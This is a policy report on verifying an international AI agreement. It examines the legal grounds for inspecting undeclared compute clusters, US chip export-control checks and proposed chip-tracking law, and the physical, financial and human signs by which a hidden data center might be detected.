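For hidden hardware, the main difficulty is that a countermeasure requires an actual breach. According to the International Law Commission, a state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If a state freezes assets over a suspicious building that turns out to contain ordinary web servers, it has itself broken the law. It would have needed the inspection to know whether it could take the countermeasure. A treaty duty to grant access helps because a state can prove that inspectors were not let in without proving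 what is in the building.

A state might argue that entering without permission is itself the countermeasure, a suspension of its duty to respect the other state's territory. Article 50 of the Commission's articles rules out the threat or use of force, so inspectors could not fight their way past the guards. Entry without force, for example by an agent posing as a technician, is less clearly ruled out. But countermeasures are permitted only to pressure the other state to comply, and a secret search may uncover facts without doing that.

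The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in 1949. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and the Royal Navy then swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The court held Albania responsible for the explosions, as Britain had suspected, but also held that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty.

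States can also use retorsion, a weaker tool that requires no prior breach. It consists of unfriendly acts that violate no obligation, and the International Law Commission lists embargoes, limits on diplomatic contacts and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. An exporting state could stop chip sales to a country on suspicion alone if no trade agreement forbids it. Such pressure may persuade a government to consent to a visit, but inspectors would still need that consent.

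Under the law of countermeasures, inspectors from an international organisation would be legally safer than inspectors sent by the requesting state. A host state in a dispute with the requesting state cannot justify retaliation against the organisation's officials as a countermeasure, because it owes their protection to the organisation and not to the requesting state.

### Self-defence

A government that believed a rival was close to building a decisive AI weapon might claim a right to act in self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers extend it to attacks that are about to happen, but disagree about how imminent an attack must be. An unregistered cluster falls well short of either standard. Months or years could pass between a training run and any military use of the model, and the other state might never use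 it that way.

Israel made a comparable claim in 1981, after it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor to prevent Iraq from building nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. A claim about a data center would usually be even weaker, because its chips have many civilian uses.

Self-defence is also unsuited to inspection. It permits a state to use the force it needs to stop an attack, but it does not oblige the other side to let inspectors in, produce records or answer questions. An air strike would probably destroy the serial numbers and logs that could have shown whether the suspicion was correct.

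### Non-parties, third countries and foreign owners

Treaties bind only the states that join them. The Permanent Court of International Justice traced the binding force of international rules to the free will of states, so two countries cannot give themselves a right to enter a third by agreement. A non-party with 100,000 unregistered chips has not breached any duty to register them, so the treaty's members could not take countermeasures, which require a breach. Without a Security Council decision, they could only ask for consent to inspect and apply pressure that is lawful without a breach.

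MIRI's proposals rely largely on such pressure. Scher and colleagues would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let its governing council ask non-parties for information, and would encourage but not require parties to help detect dangerous AI work there. If pressure failed, Scher and colleagues would allow coalition members to escalate to other means of disrupting a project. Any use of force against a non-party would need Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence, because the coalition's own agreement could not make it lawful.

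A state decides who may enter a data center on its territory, even if the owner is foreign. If a Chinese company runs a data center in Malaysia, for example, China could order the company to hand over its records but could not authorise an inspection there. Inspectors could enter if Malaysia had joined an agreement and China had not, but not if only China had joined. The parties could close this gap by forbidding their companies to place large clusters in any country that has not promised access.

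A government's facilities abroad are more complicated. In the OPCW's treaty text, the country where such a facility stands is the "Host State", the state that owns it is the inspected party, and a request for a challenge inspection must name both. An AI agreement would need to settle whether this also applies when a government rents part of a commercial data hall. Otherwise, each state could say the other was responsible for the chips.

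Embassies are an exception. According to the International Law Commission, a state entitled to take countermeasures must still respect the inviolability of diplomatic premises. Under MIRI's threshold, a single modern server in an embassy basement could count as an undeclared cluster.

### What national law has to add

A treaty places duties on governments, but most data centers belong to companies. A government that has promised access therefore needs a national law that lets it compel owners to admit inspectors. One example is the US legislation that implements the chemical weapons treaty, which is in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

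Before any inspection, the US government must ask the owner or whoever is in charge of the premises for consent. They may refuse for any reason, or for none. The government can then apply to a judge for a warrant, normally without the owner present. What it has to show depends on the type of inspection:

- **A routine inspection** requires an administrative warrant. The government submits a sworn statement that the Convention is in force, that the site has to report data and is subject to routine inspection, and that the inspectors selected it by the agreed procedure, which for some plants means at random. The statement also sets out the purpose, the areas and items to search, and the dates. It needs no evidence of wrongdoing, and if it is complete, the judge must promptly issue the warrant.
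- **A challenge inspection** requires a criminal search warrant. The government has to show probable cause, the standard that US police must meet to search a house, and describe exactly what it wants to search. It gives the judge the requesting state's evidence or reasons, along with any other evidence that someone has violated the implementing law.

Anyone who then wilfully refuses entry or obstructs the inspection breaks the law.

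The requirement of probable cause could clash with the Convention, which doesn't require the requesting state to convince an American judge. That state may have good intelligence that it doesn't want to reveal in a US court, and without it the judge may find the evidence insufficient. The Convention's verification annex partly allows for this conflict, because a state may take its constitutional rules on searches and property into account when it grants access. The United States would probably insist on similar wording in an AI agreement. A rival could reasonably worry that American courts would then keep its inspectors out, while its own government could open any site in its territory by decree.

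The U.S. Code contains an even larger exception, which lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security. Article IX contains no such exemption, and the Convention does not allow states to opt out of any of its articles through reservations when they join. Under an AI agreement, a president could claim that inspecting almost any data center worth inspecting may threaten national security. Other governments would want the same power, and the duty to grant access would then mean little.

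Judges would also have to work quickly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, a state may get only 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team lands, and it must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival. This leaves about two days to obtain a warrant. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give a government 24 hours to provide access.

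A law on data center inspections would have to differ from the chemical one. Under the chemical law, inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel or research data, or any sales data except shipment records, unless the Convention requires it. Shipment records would help to trace smuggled chips. But if a host country adopted the same list, inspectors might be unable to find out who was renting a cluster, which matters under the US rule of November 2026. Consent is also more complicated for data centers, because one company may own the building, another may own the servers, and a third may rent them. The law would have to specify whose permission is enough.

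### Which basis could support which visits

Only a treaty, backed by matching national laws, could support a routine right to inspect. Inspectors could use that right year after year without negotiating each visit from scratch, and the United States and China could both accept it without giving up their UN Security Council vetoes. In ordinary circumstances, a state that refuses an inspection is in breach only if a treaty obliges it to accept one.

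The alternatives suit exceptional visits at best. One-off consent is available now, but it would most likely serve to clear a state that has nothing to hide. A Security Council decision could require a country that never joined the agreement to admit inspectors, but any permanent member could protect that country with a veto. Countermeasures can put pressure on a state that keeps inspectors out, but neither countermeasures nor self-defence gives anyone a right to enter and inspect.

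Negotiating a treaty could take years. In the meantime, two governments could invite each other to inspect a few sites and test the terms on access, secrecy and warrants that a later treaty would need.

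## Inspections that already take place under chip export controls

US officials already visit foreign companies to check what happened to American chips, although no treaty gives them the right to enter. BIS, the US export control agency, calls these visits end-use checks. They work because a company that refuses one risks losing its supply of American technology.

### What happens during a check

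BIS officers, or other US officials acting for BIS, make two kinds of visit. A pre-license check, made before BIS decides on an export licence, tests whether the buyer exists and is a plausible user of the goods. A post-shipment verification, made after delivery, checks that the goods are where the buyer said they would be.

The buyer has to produce the goods for visual inspection or show documents that explain where they went, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Some checks fail because officials cannot locate the buyer. One BIS notice in the Federal Register mentions buyers that officials could not find at the address on the export papers or reach by telephone or email.

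The host government must agree to the visit, since a check is official work on foreign soil. Singapore has been willing to do so. In June 2025, BIS officers visited Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that buys Nvidia chips, and examined its goods, documents and compliance with the declared end use, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Suspicion remained after the visit, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed and six related companies over the risk that they would divert chips.

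In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits under a 2004 understanding with the US government. Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer and former US Commerce official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry routinely constrained the checks and sometimes gave BIS only half a day. Half a day might be enough to inspect a machine tool, but an official with four hours to check 8,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips (about 20,000 H100e), mounted eight to a server, would have about 14 seconds per server.

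BIS also has few staff for these checks. In the early 2020s it had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad and completed roughly 1,000 to 2,000 checks a year across all controlled goods. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Inspectors who rely on the paperwork can also end up in the wrong country. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to Singapore's figures for 2025. Most went straight to other destinations, so an official who visited the buyer's office would often have found no chips.

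### How an unfinished check becomes a penalty

A company that BIS cannot vouch for may go on its Unverified List. The rule, in eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) to persons listed*, the official online text of US regulations, was in force in August 2026 and gives three examples of when this can happen:

- The company cannot show what became of the goods.
- BIS cannot confirm that the company exists or is genuine.
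- The host government's lack of cooperation prevents the check.

Listing is a moderate penalty. Suppliers can no longer use licence exceptions, the standing permissions to ship without applying for a licence. If the goods need no licence, the supplier must obtain a signed statement from the company before shipping. In the statement, the company declares the end use and final destination, and agrees to cooperate with US checks on any controlled item in its transactions of the past five years.

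The Entity List is much harsher. Companies on it need licences for more goods, and BIS is likely to refuse them. In October 2022 BIS connected the two lists with a pair of deadlines, which JD Supra, a publisher of legal commentary, describes:

1. BIS requests a check, which has to take place within 60 days.
2. If it does not, BIS starts the process of putting the company on the Unverified List.
3. If BIS lists the company because its government did not cooperate, a second period of 60 days begins.
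4. If the check is still impossible at the end of that period, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

The deadlines come from a policy memorandum rather than the Unverified List regulation, so BIS could change or drop them without amending the regulation.

The first results came in December 2022. BIS put nine Russian organisations on the Entity List because officials had been unable to complete checks for 60 days or more, and took 26 Chinese companies off the Unverified List, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS normally removes a company only after completing a check, so the Chinese ministry had presumably allowed most of these checks. Russia had less reason to allow them because sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine had already cut its companies off from most American technology,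 and a further listing did them little additional harm.

### Why the United States needs no right of entry

Refusing an end-use check does not break international law. The United States responds to a refusal with retorsion, a lawful but unfriendly measure, by restricting future sales, so allowing checks is one condition of continued supply.

This arrangement also avoids most of the problem of proof that comes with countermeasures. BIS doesn't need to establish that a company smuggled anything, because an unfinished check is enough to put it on the Unverified List. An honest company can therefore suffer for its government's decision, which is harsh but gives the company a strong motive to press its own ministry to schedule the visit. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's top enforcement official, gave a different justification. According to Export Compliance Daily, he said BIS would list companies when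 a host government prevented timely checks, to keep American technology from being diverted in ways that could harm US national security.

A check can reveal that a company never had a plausible use for its chips, but it is a poor way to catch a company that expects the inspectors, because the process is slow. Sixty days is long enough to empty a data hall or borrow replacements for missing chips before the visit.

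### Site reviews as a condition of a licence

An exporting state can make buyers agree to visits before it allows a sale, rather than waiting until it suspects them. The United States has done this through its Validated End User programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) vets a buyer once, and suppliers can then ship approved goods to it without a licence for each order. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a version of the programme for data centers, whose operators had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

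BIS removed the data center version in its November 2026 rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to chips, according to National Law Review. The general programme, which also requires buyers to accept on-site reviews, remains available.

For chips going to China, BIS has mostly chosen conditions that it can check from within the United States. Its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must first test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance, but this test cannot show where the chips go after export. The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site and how the buyer screens its customers, and must list intended remote users from China and several other countries. BIS may confirm these claims by "any methods it deems appropriate",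 which could include a visit, but the rule does not require the buyer to accept one.

The November rule puts pressure on governments too. Exports to the five newly listed countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need no licence if the recipient belongs to a US-headquartered company and the parties meet monthly reporting requirements. When deciding whether to license other exports to these countries, BIS considers how well the country coordinates with it on enforcement. A government that blocks one check could therefore harm every local data center that needs American chips. The Commerce Department will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures such as import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

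Because the November rule depends on who rents the computing power, BIS also expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how data centers screen their customers. If an operator will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before going ahead with the sale.

### Visits by the manufacturer

Chip makers sometimes inspect their customers' sites themselves. In one case from Epoch AI's notes on smuggling, a broker known as William was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company, and the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff.

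Nvidia staff visited to check that the equipment was properly installed, as any maker of expensive machinery might. Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips among its alleged smuggling cases. Confirming that servers work during a visit does not show that they will stay in the building. Nvidia has also looked for missing hardware, and it catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites after questions arose about that company.

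Manufacturers have some advantages over BIS because they know what they shipped, their engineers can recognise it, and a customer may admit a supplier more readily than a foreign official. But they also want to keep selling. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion of controlled American products was "insignificant" and "a drop in the ocean" beside China's existing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Epoch's median estimate, however, is that smuggled compute makes up roughly a third of China's total. A company that holds Nvidia's view has little reason to search hard, and its findings would need an outside check before another government could rely on them.

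### A duty to verify where chips are

As of 3 December 2026, Congress has not made chip makers verify the location of chips they have sold. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025, would do so. It would also oblige them to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. A July 2025 draft, House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted several methods:

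- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved address
- periodic certificates from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips
- location signals exchanged between the chip and a trusted server
- other mechanisms approved by the Commerce Department

The first method would turn occasional visits into regular ones. It would still need the customer's agreement, since Congress cannot give an American company the right to enter a foreign data center. The signals would need no visit. They are the hardest option to evade, according to MIT Technology Review, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research center, concluded in September that they are also the cheapest. Infobae points out that the bill would only show where chips are and would not disable those that had been diverted.

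In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's later conduct supports his account. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology.

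The bill has not become law, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to the bill record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Including it in the defence bill helps its supporters because Trump wants the military spending and would find that bill hard to veto. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures will pass. His estimate covers several measures, so the odds for location verification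 alone may be lower.

### Objections from the countries concerned

Other governments object mainly to the reach of American law. The United States claims authority over many advanced chips made abroad, even after a foreign company builds them into a foreign server. BIS may therefore want to check a chip made in Taiwan, inside a server assembled in a third country, at a data center in Malaysia. Beijing calls such claims long-arm jurisdiction. Singapore's position is milder. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to facilitate US checks but said that his government is "not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries", according to The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026).

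The checks are also one-sided, since US officials visit foreign data centers under these rules but nobody visits American ones in return. Even a cooperative host may receive less information than it provides. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law and asked Washington for information, but Wong said that "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He wants a mechanism that lets the United States do its own enforcement in Singapore.

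The US government answers that it may decide who receives its technology and on what terms. This is convincing for a company that accepted the terms when it bought the chips. It is less convincing when the November rule applies to chips bought earlier, under terms that did not mention the customers who now matter under the rule. The argument also does little to answer the complaint that the inspections are one-sided. A seller can impose checks on its customers without accepting any itself, but two rivals negotiating a treaty would each expect to inspect the other.

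### Hardware and companies outside this system

The threat to stop supplies works only on someone who still expects to receive them. A company on the Entity List has already lost most of what BIS could take away, although the hope of getting off the list may persuade some to cooperate. Megaspeed promised to cooperate with US authorities shortly before Washington moved to list it. Holders of smuggled chips are even harder to pressure, because they bought from a middleman, may never have signed anything for BIS, and would reveal themselves by agreeing to a check.

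American leverage over China's data centers has shrunk. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from chip sales to them was near zero. BIS can still threaten to withhold other technology, and some Chinese companies may want H200s badly enough to accept inspections. But chips that China designs and makes without American technology are outside US export controls. The United States would need China's consent to inspect a data center full of them, either for that one visit or through a treaty.

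## Physical and human signs of a hidden cluster

A state that wants an inspection must first name the building it wants to inspect. An undeclared cluster uses a lot of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, and people have to build it, equip it and keep it running. Outsiders can look for signs of all this, but most of the signs also fit sites unrelated to AI.

In a hypothetical case, State B belongs to an agreement that requires it to register large clusters. Another state suspects that an unregistered hall in State B holds 20,000 H100e.

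### How much electricity the hall would use

If the hall contained H100s, it would draw roughly 30 MW. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW each. The chips themselves use less than half of that, and other server parts and network switches use the rest.

Other estimates are a little lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates 1.3 kW per chip from the data sheet for Nvidia's H100 server, which would put the hall at 26 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* rounds to 1 kW, which would put it at 20 MW. Cooling adds to the server figures. It used 25–40% of all electricity in older air-cooled data centers, according to Teague and colleagues, and at 25% the 26 MW would rise to about 35 MW. So 30 MW is a fair middle figure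 for H100s.

Newer chips need much less electricity for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data center in Nebraska runs 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, not counting cooling, or 1.2 kW per H100e. It projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. With that mix of chips, State B's hall would need only about 9 MW before cooling. An outsider who managed to measure 30 MW going into the computers therefore couldn't tell from that alone whether the hall held 20,000 H100e or nearly 70,000.

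Thirty megawatts is small for a leading AI data center. xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with about 200,000 GPUs, has a stated capacity of 300 MW. But 30 MW is ordinary for heavy industry, where a large paper mill or chemical plant can use as much and an aluminium smelter uses far more. Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI clusters even more closely, because they are also halls full of processors. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A cluster's demand hardly changes between day and night, which distinguishes it from an office block but not from a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter. State B's grid operator would certainly know about the hall, but its electricity use alone would not show that it contained AI chips.

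### What outsiders can observe

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. Five need no access to the suspected state's sites: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The survey gives a precedent for each from another field and recommends combining them, because none is reliable alone. Customs data is mainly useful for counting chips. The table below covers the signs that can point to a particular building.

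| Sign | Who can observe it | Innocent sites that look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Steady electricity demand | Local utility and grid operator | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| Cooling plant | Anyone with good satellite images | Ordinary data centers, some large commercial buildings |
| Waste heat | Owners and customers of thermal satellites | Cryptocurrency mines, factories |
| Construction | Anyone with satellite images, local permit offices | Warehouses, ordinary data centers |
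| Network traffic | Telecom companies, intelligence agencies | Any business that moves large files |
| Noise and vibration | Anyone with sensors close to the site | Other plants with compressors and fans |
| Specialised equipment | Suppliers and their governments | Any new data center |
| Large payments | Banks and financial regulators | Any cloud company that is expanding |
| Staff | Employees, contractors, neighbours | Other secret work, such as military computing |

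The cooling plant is the only sign with a measured detection rate. *How to Catch a GPU* takes the rate from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centers in satellite images. The classifier recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest site it missed drew 3.2 MW, so the test shows little about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. State B's hall would fall roughly in that range if it used the mix of chips that Epoch AI projects for the Omaha site in 2028. The detection rate also doesn't show how often the classifier would flag an innocent building.

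The classifier works on large sites because their cooling is unusual. Operators generally find big cooling towers economic only above 5 to 10 MW. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A hall with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers beside a building as small as State B's hall would stand out. It would not be conclusive, though, because the United States has millions of commercial buildings, and even 3% of them is a large number.

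Cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of a site's size. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus, based on counting its coolers, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. According to TechSpot, fan speed alone can change such an estimate by a factor of two. With an error of that size in either direction, an analyst might estimate State B's hall at anywhere from 15 to 60 MW.

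Thermal images can show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows the cooling systems and substations of a Texas data center. The data center belongs to a bitcoin mining company, so the image also illustrates that heat reveals little about what the machines are doing.

Satellites are most useful while a site is under construction. The developer of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but FAS found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from that month and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Before the roof goes on, images may show how many rows of servers a hall will hold. Once a site is finished, little changes outside except the cars in the car park. FAS considers ordinary satellite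 images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. The sites it studied were at least 50 to 100 MW, much larger than State B's hall.

This is less optimistic than Clymer's result but compatible with it, because recognising a data center in a picture is much easier than finding one in a large country. Epoch AI searches permits, company documents and satellite images for large AI data centers. By November 2025 its map covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. That figure measures the search's progress and cannot be used as a detection rate, because Epoch started with the biggest and most visible sites.

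Aircraft can photograph a site in more detail than satellites but need permission to fly over it. In 2025, critics of xAI commissioned a flight over its Colossus site in Memphis and photographed 35 gas turbines, where the company had permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. Local residents already knew where to look and nobody could stop the plane, but a foreign government would probably have neither advantage in State B.

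Network links are a weak sign of a cluster in a single hall, because the enormous amounts of data its chips exchange during training stay inside the building. Outside traffic, such as downloads of training data, is modest and irregular. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of compressors and fans, even from underground, but someone has to place them close by. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore treats them as a way to confirm a suspicion about a known site.

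Even if outsiders identify a data center, they may not know who is using it. Landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are, according to Lawfare. Not knowing the user matters more for the US export rules, which can depend on who the customer is, than for a duty to register.

### Suppliers and payments

Besides chips, a data center needs transformers, cooling units, switches and backup generators, and the companies that sell this equipment to State B keep records. An order for 30 MW of cooling with no registered data center at the delivery address would be a good reason to ask questions, though it would not show what kind of computers the buyer planned to cool.

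The hall would also be expensive. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Google's Omaha site at $9 billion, or about $45,000 per H100e. State B's hall would cost around $900 million at that rate, or closer to $330 million at the cost Epoch projects for 2028. Payments of this size usually pass through banks, which in many countries must report suspicious transactions. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a US bank whose report in the early 2010s exposed an international bribery scheme, after which the authorities seized more than $100 million.

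Financial records are probably more useful for tracing the owner of a suspicious data hall than for finding the hall. Banks are good at spotting a customer whose spending does not fit its business, but a state-backed cloud company that buys servers looks normal. Foreign investigators will also see little of a payment between two banks inside the suspected state.

### People who know about the hall

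Somebody in State B knows what is in the building. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rely heavily on this. Their paper, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six largely independent layers of verification:

1. security features inside AI chips
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure things like the chips' power use
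4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work

Ideally, any one of these layers could verify an agreement if the others failed. Each layer has to perform four tasks, and finding undeclared clusters is probably the hardest of them for the first three layers. A sensor can only monitor a chip it is attached to. If State B filled its hall before anyone tracked or modified its chips, the search would depend mainly on the three layers that rely on people.

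The case for those layers is that large secrets are hard to keep. Baker and colleagues counted the people developers publicly credit for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The developers define contributors differently, and the lists probably omit many people who would notice something, such as builders and maintenance staff.

If *n* people know about a breach and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

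1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person had a 1% chance of reporting the cluster (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 287 people would report it is 94%. With 30 people, it is 26%. Assuming independence is generous, because a government can choose people it trusts and watch them closely, so their silence is likely to be correlated. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear for this reason. They also expect the number of people involved to fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

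State B's hall would need some staff even if few of them developed models. While Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a training run on 20,000 H100s would be interrupted about every two and a half hours. Engineers can deal with some failures remotely, but only someone in the hall can replace a failed cable or clean a fibre connector.

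A technician may still not know that the hall is undeclared. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially view some of what their employer has told inspectors, so they can compare it with what they see at work. They also suggest anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Wasil and colleagues point to the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 three people exposed the misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch and later received $83 million between them.

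This precedent is encouraging for cases where a company hides a cluster from its own government. It is much less encouraging where a government hides one from other states, because the whistleblower would be reporting the people who should protect him. Both papers recommend regular face-to-face meetings between inspectors and staff, which make it harder to cut employees off from the inspectors. State B would have to allow those meetings and tell the inspectors whom to meet, which is difficult when it denies using the building.

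Intelligence agencies don't need State B's cooperation to look for a hidden cluster. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself. But other states may have to take an intelligence agency's word for what it found.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, supplier information and financial audits only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. But trying to evade them usually involves more people. In one of their examples, a state that builds a data center under water to avoid satellites has to hire one of the few companies that have done such work.

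### Data centers under water

In September 2026, Teague and colleagues examined whether an AI cluster could be hidden on the seabed. They reviewed existing underwater data centers, worked out what a training run on 100,000 H100e would need there, and estimated whether outsiders could detect it. Their work is a desk study with order-of-magnitude calculations, and nobody has built anything similar. The hypothetical cluster would use 150 to 200 MW, whereas Microsoft's best-known underwater experiment, which ended in 2020, used 240 kW. It would consist of 75 to 100 steel pods covering 1.7 to 9 hectares.

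Power and cooling are manageable for an undersea cluster, since undersea cables already carry far more electricity than it would need and cold water is plentiful. Maintenance is the main obstacle. At the failure rate Meta recorded, a training run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and with current designs a sealed pod must be lifted out of the sea for repair. A wealthy state could install many spares instead, but the cluster would be slow and expensive, and would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than performance.

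Heat would rarely reveal such a cluster. The temperature rise in the water is approximately

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

where *P* is the heat released per second, *c* is the heat that warms a cubic metre of water by one degree, *v* is the speed of the current, *w* is the width of the cluster and *d* is the depth of water that the heat mixes into. In nearly still water, 150 MW would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or up to 2.4 °C in summer, when the heat stays in the upper layer. Along most open coasts the current is fast enough to keep the rise below the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Satellites that can measure sea temperature precisely also have coarse resolution.

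Sound is slightly more promising. The transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could detect them from 5 to 20 km away. A coastal state's territorial sea extends about 22 km from shore, so the microphones would usually have to be inside it. Ships, offshore platforms and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, and a single wind turbine may be louder than the whole cluster. To confirm a find, inspectors would probably have to send in a small robotic submarine with sonar, and Teague and colleagues think an agreement would need to expressly allow this.

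Satellite cameras and radar cannot detect pods 30 metres underwater, but they can detect the ships that install them. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle power cables. Most cable-laying ships can be tracked by the transponders that commercial ships carry. There are also few shipyards that can build large pressure vessels. Satellites would therefore be most likely to detect a cluster during construction or repairs, although a cable laid before monitoring began might go unnoticed.

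Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can walk in, than a seabed site. This is a judgement, as they did not study land sites in the same detail. It seems right for a cluster as small as State B's, which would be difficult to maintain on the seabed and not especially hard to house on land. Searchers should spend most of their effort on land.

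### One large hall or many small ones

State B could also divide the same 20,000 H100e between many buildings. The table shows how the signs change. The power figures assume 1.5 kW per H100e, and the rest come from *How to Catch a GPU*. The last column gives that paper's estimates of how many data centers worldwide are at least roughly that big. The true numbers are probably higher, since the underlying count misses many sites in China.

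| Layout | Power per site | Typical cooling equipment | Data centers to search among |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 20,000 H100e | 30 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 (above 10 MW) |
| 20 sites of 1,000 H100e | 1.5 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 (above 1 MW) |
| 200 sites of 100 H100e | 150 kW | Air conditioning like that on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 (above 0.1 MW) |

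The smallest sites would also be very hard to tell apart from the millions of ordinary businesses with similar electricity bills. A satellite search that worked well for the single hall would be almost useless here.

More sites give searchers more chances to find one. If each of twenty sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 64%. But under a registration threshold of 10,000 H100e, finding a building with 1,000 would not prove a breach unless someone could link it to the other nineteen. Under MIRI's threshold of 16 H100e, any one of the buildings would be a breach, and its delivery records and staff might lead inspectors to the rest.

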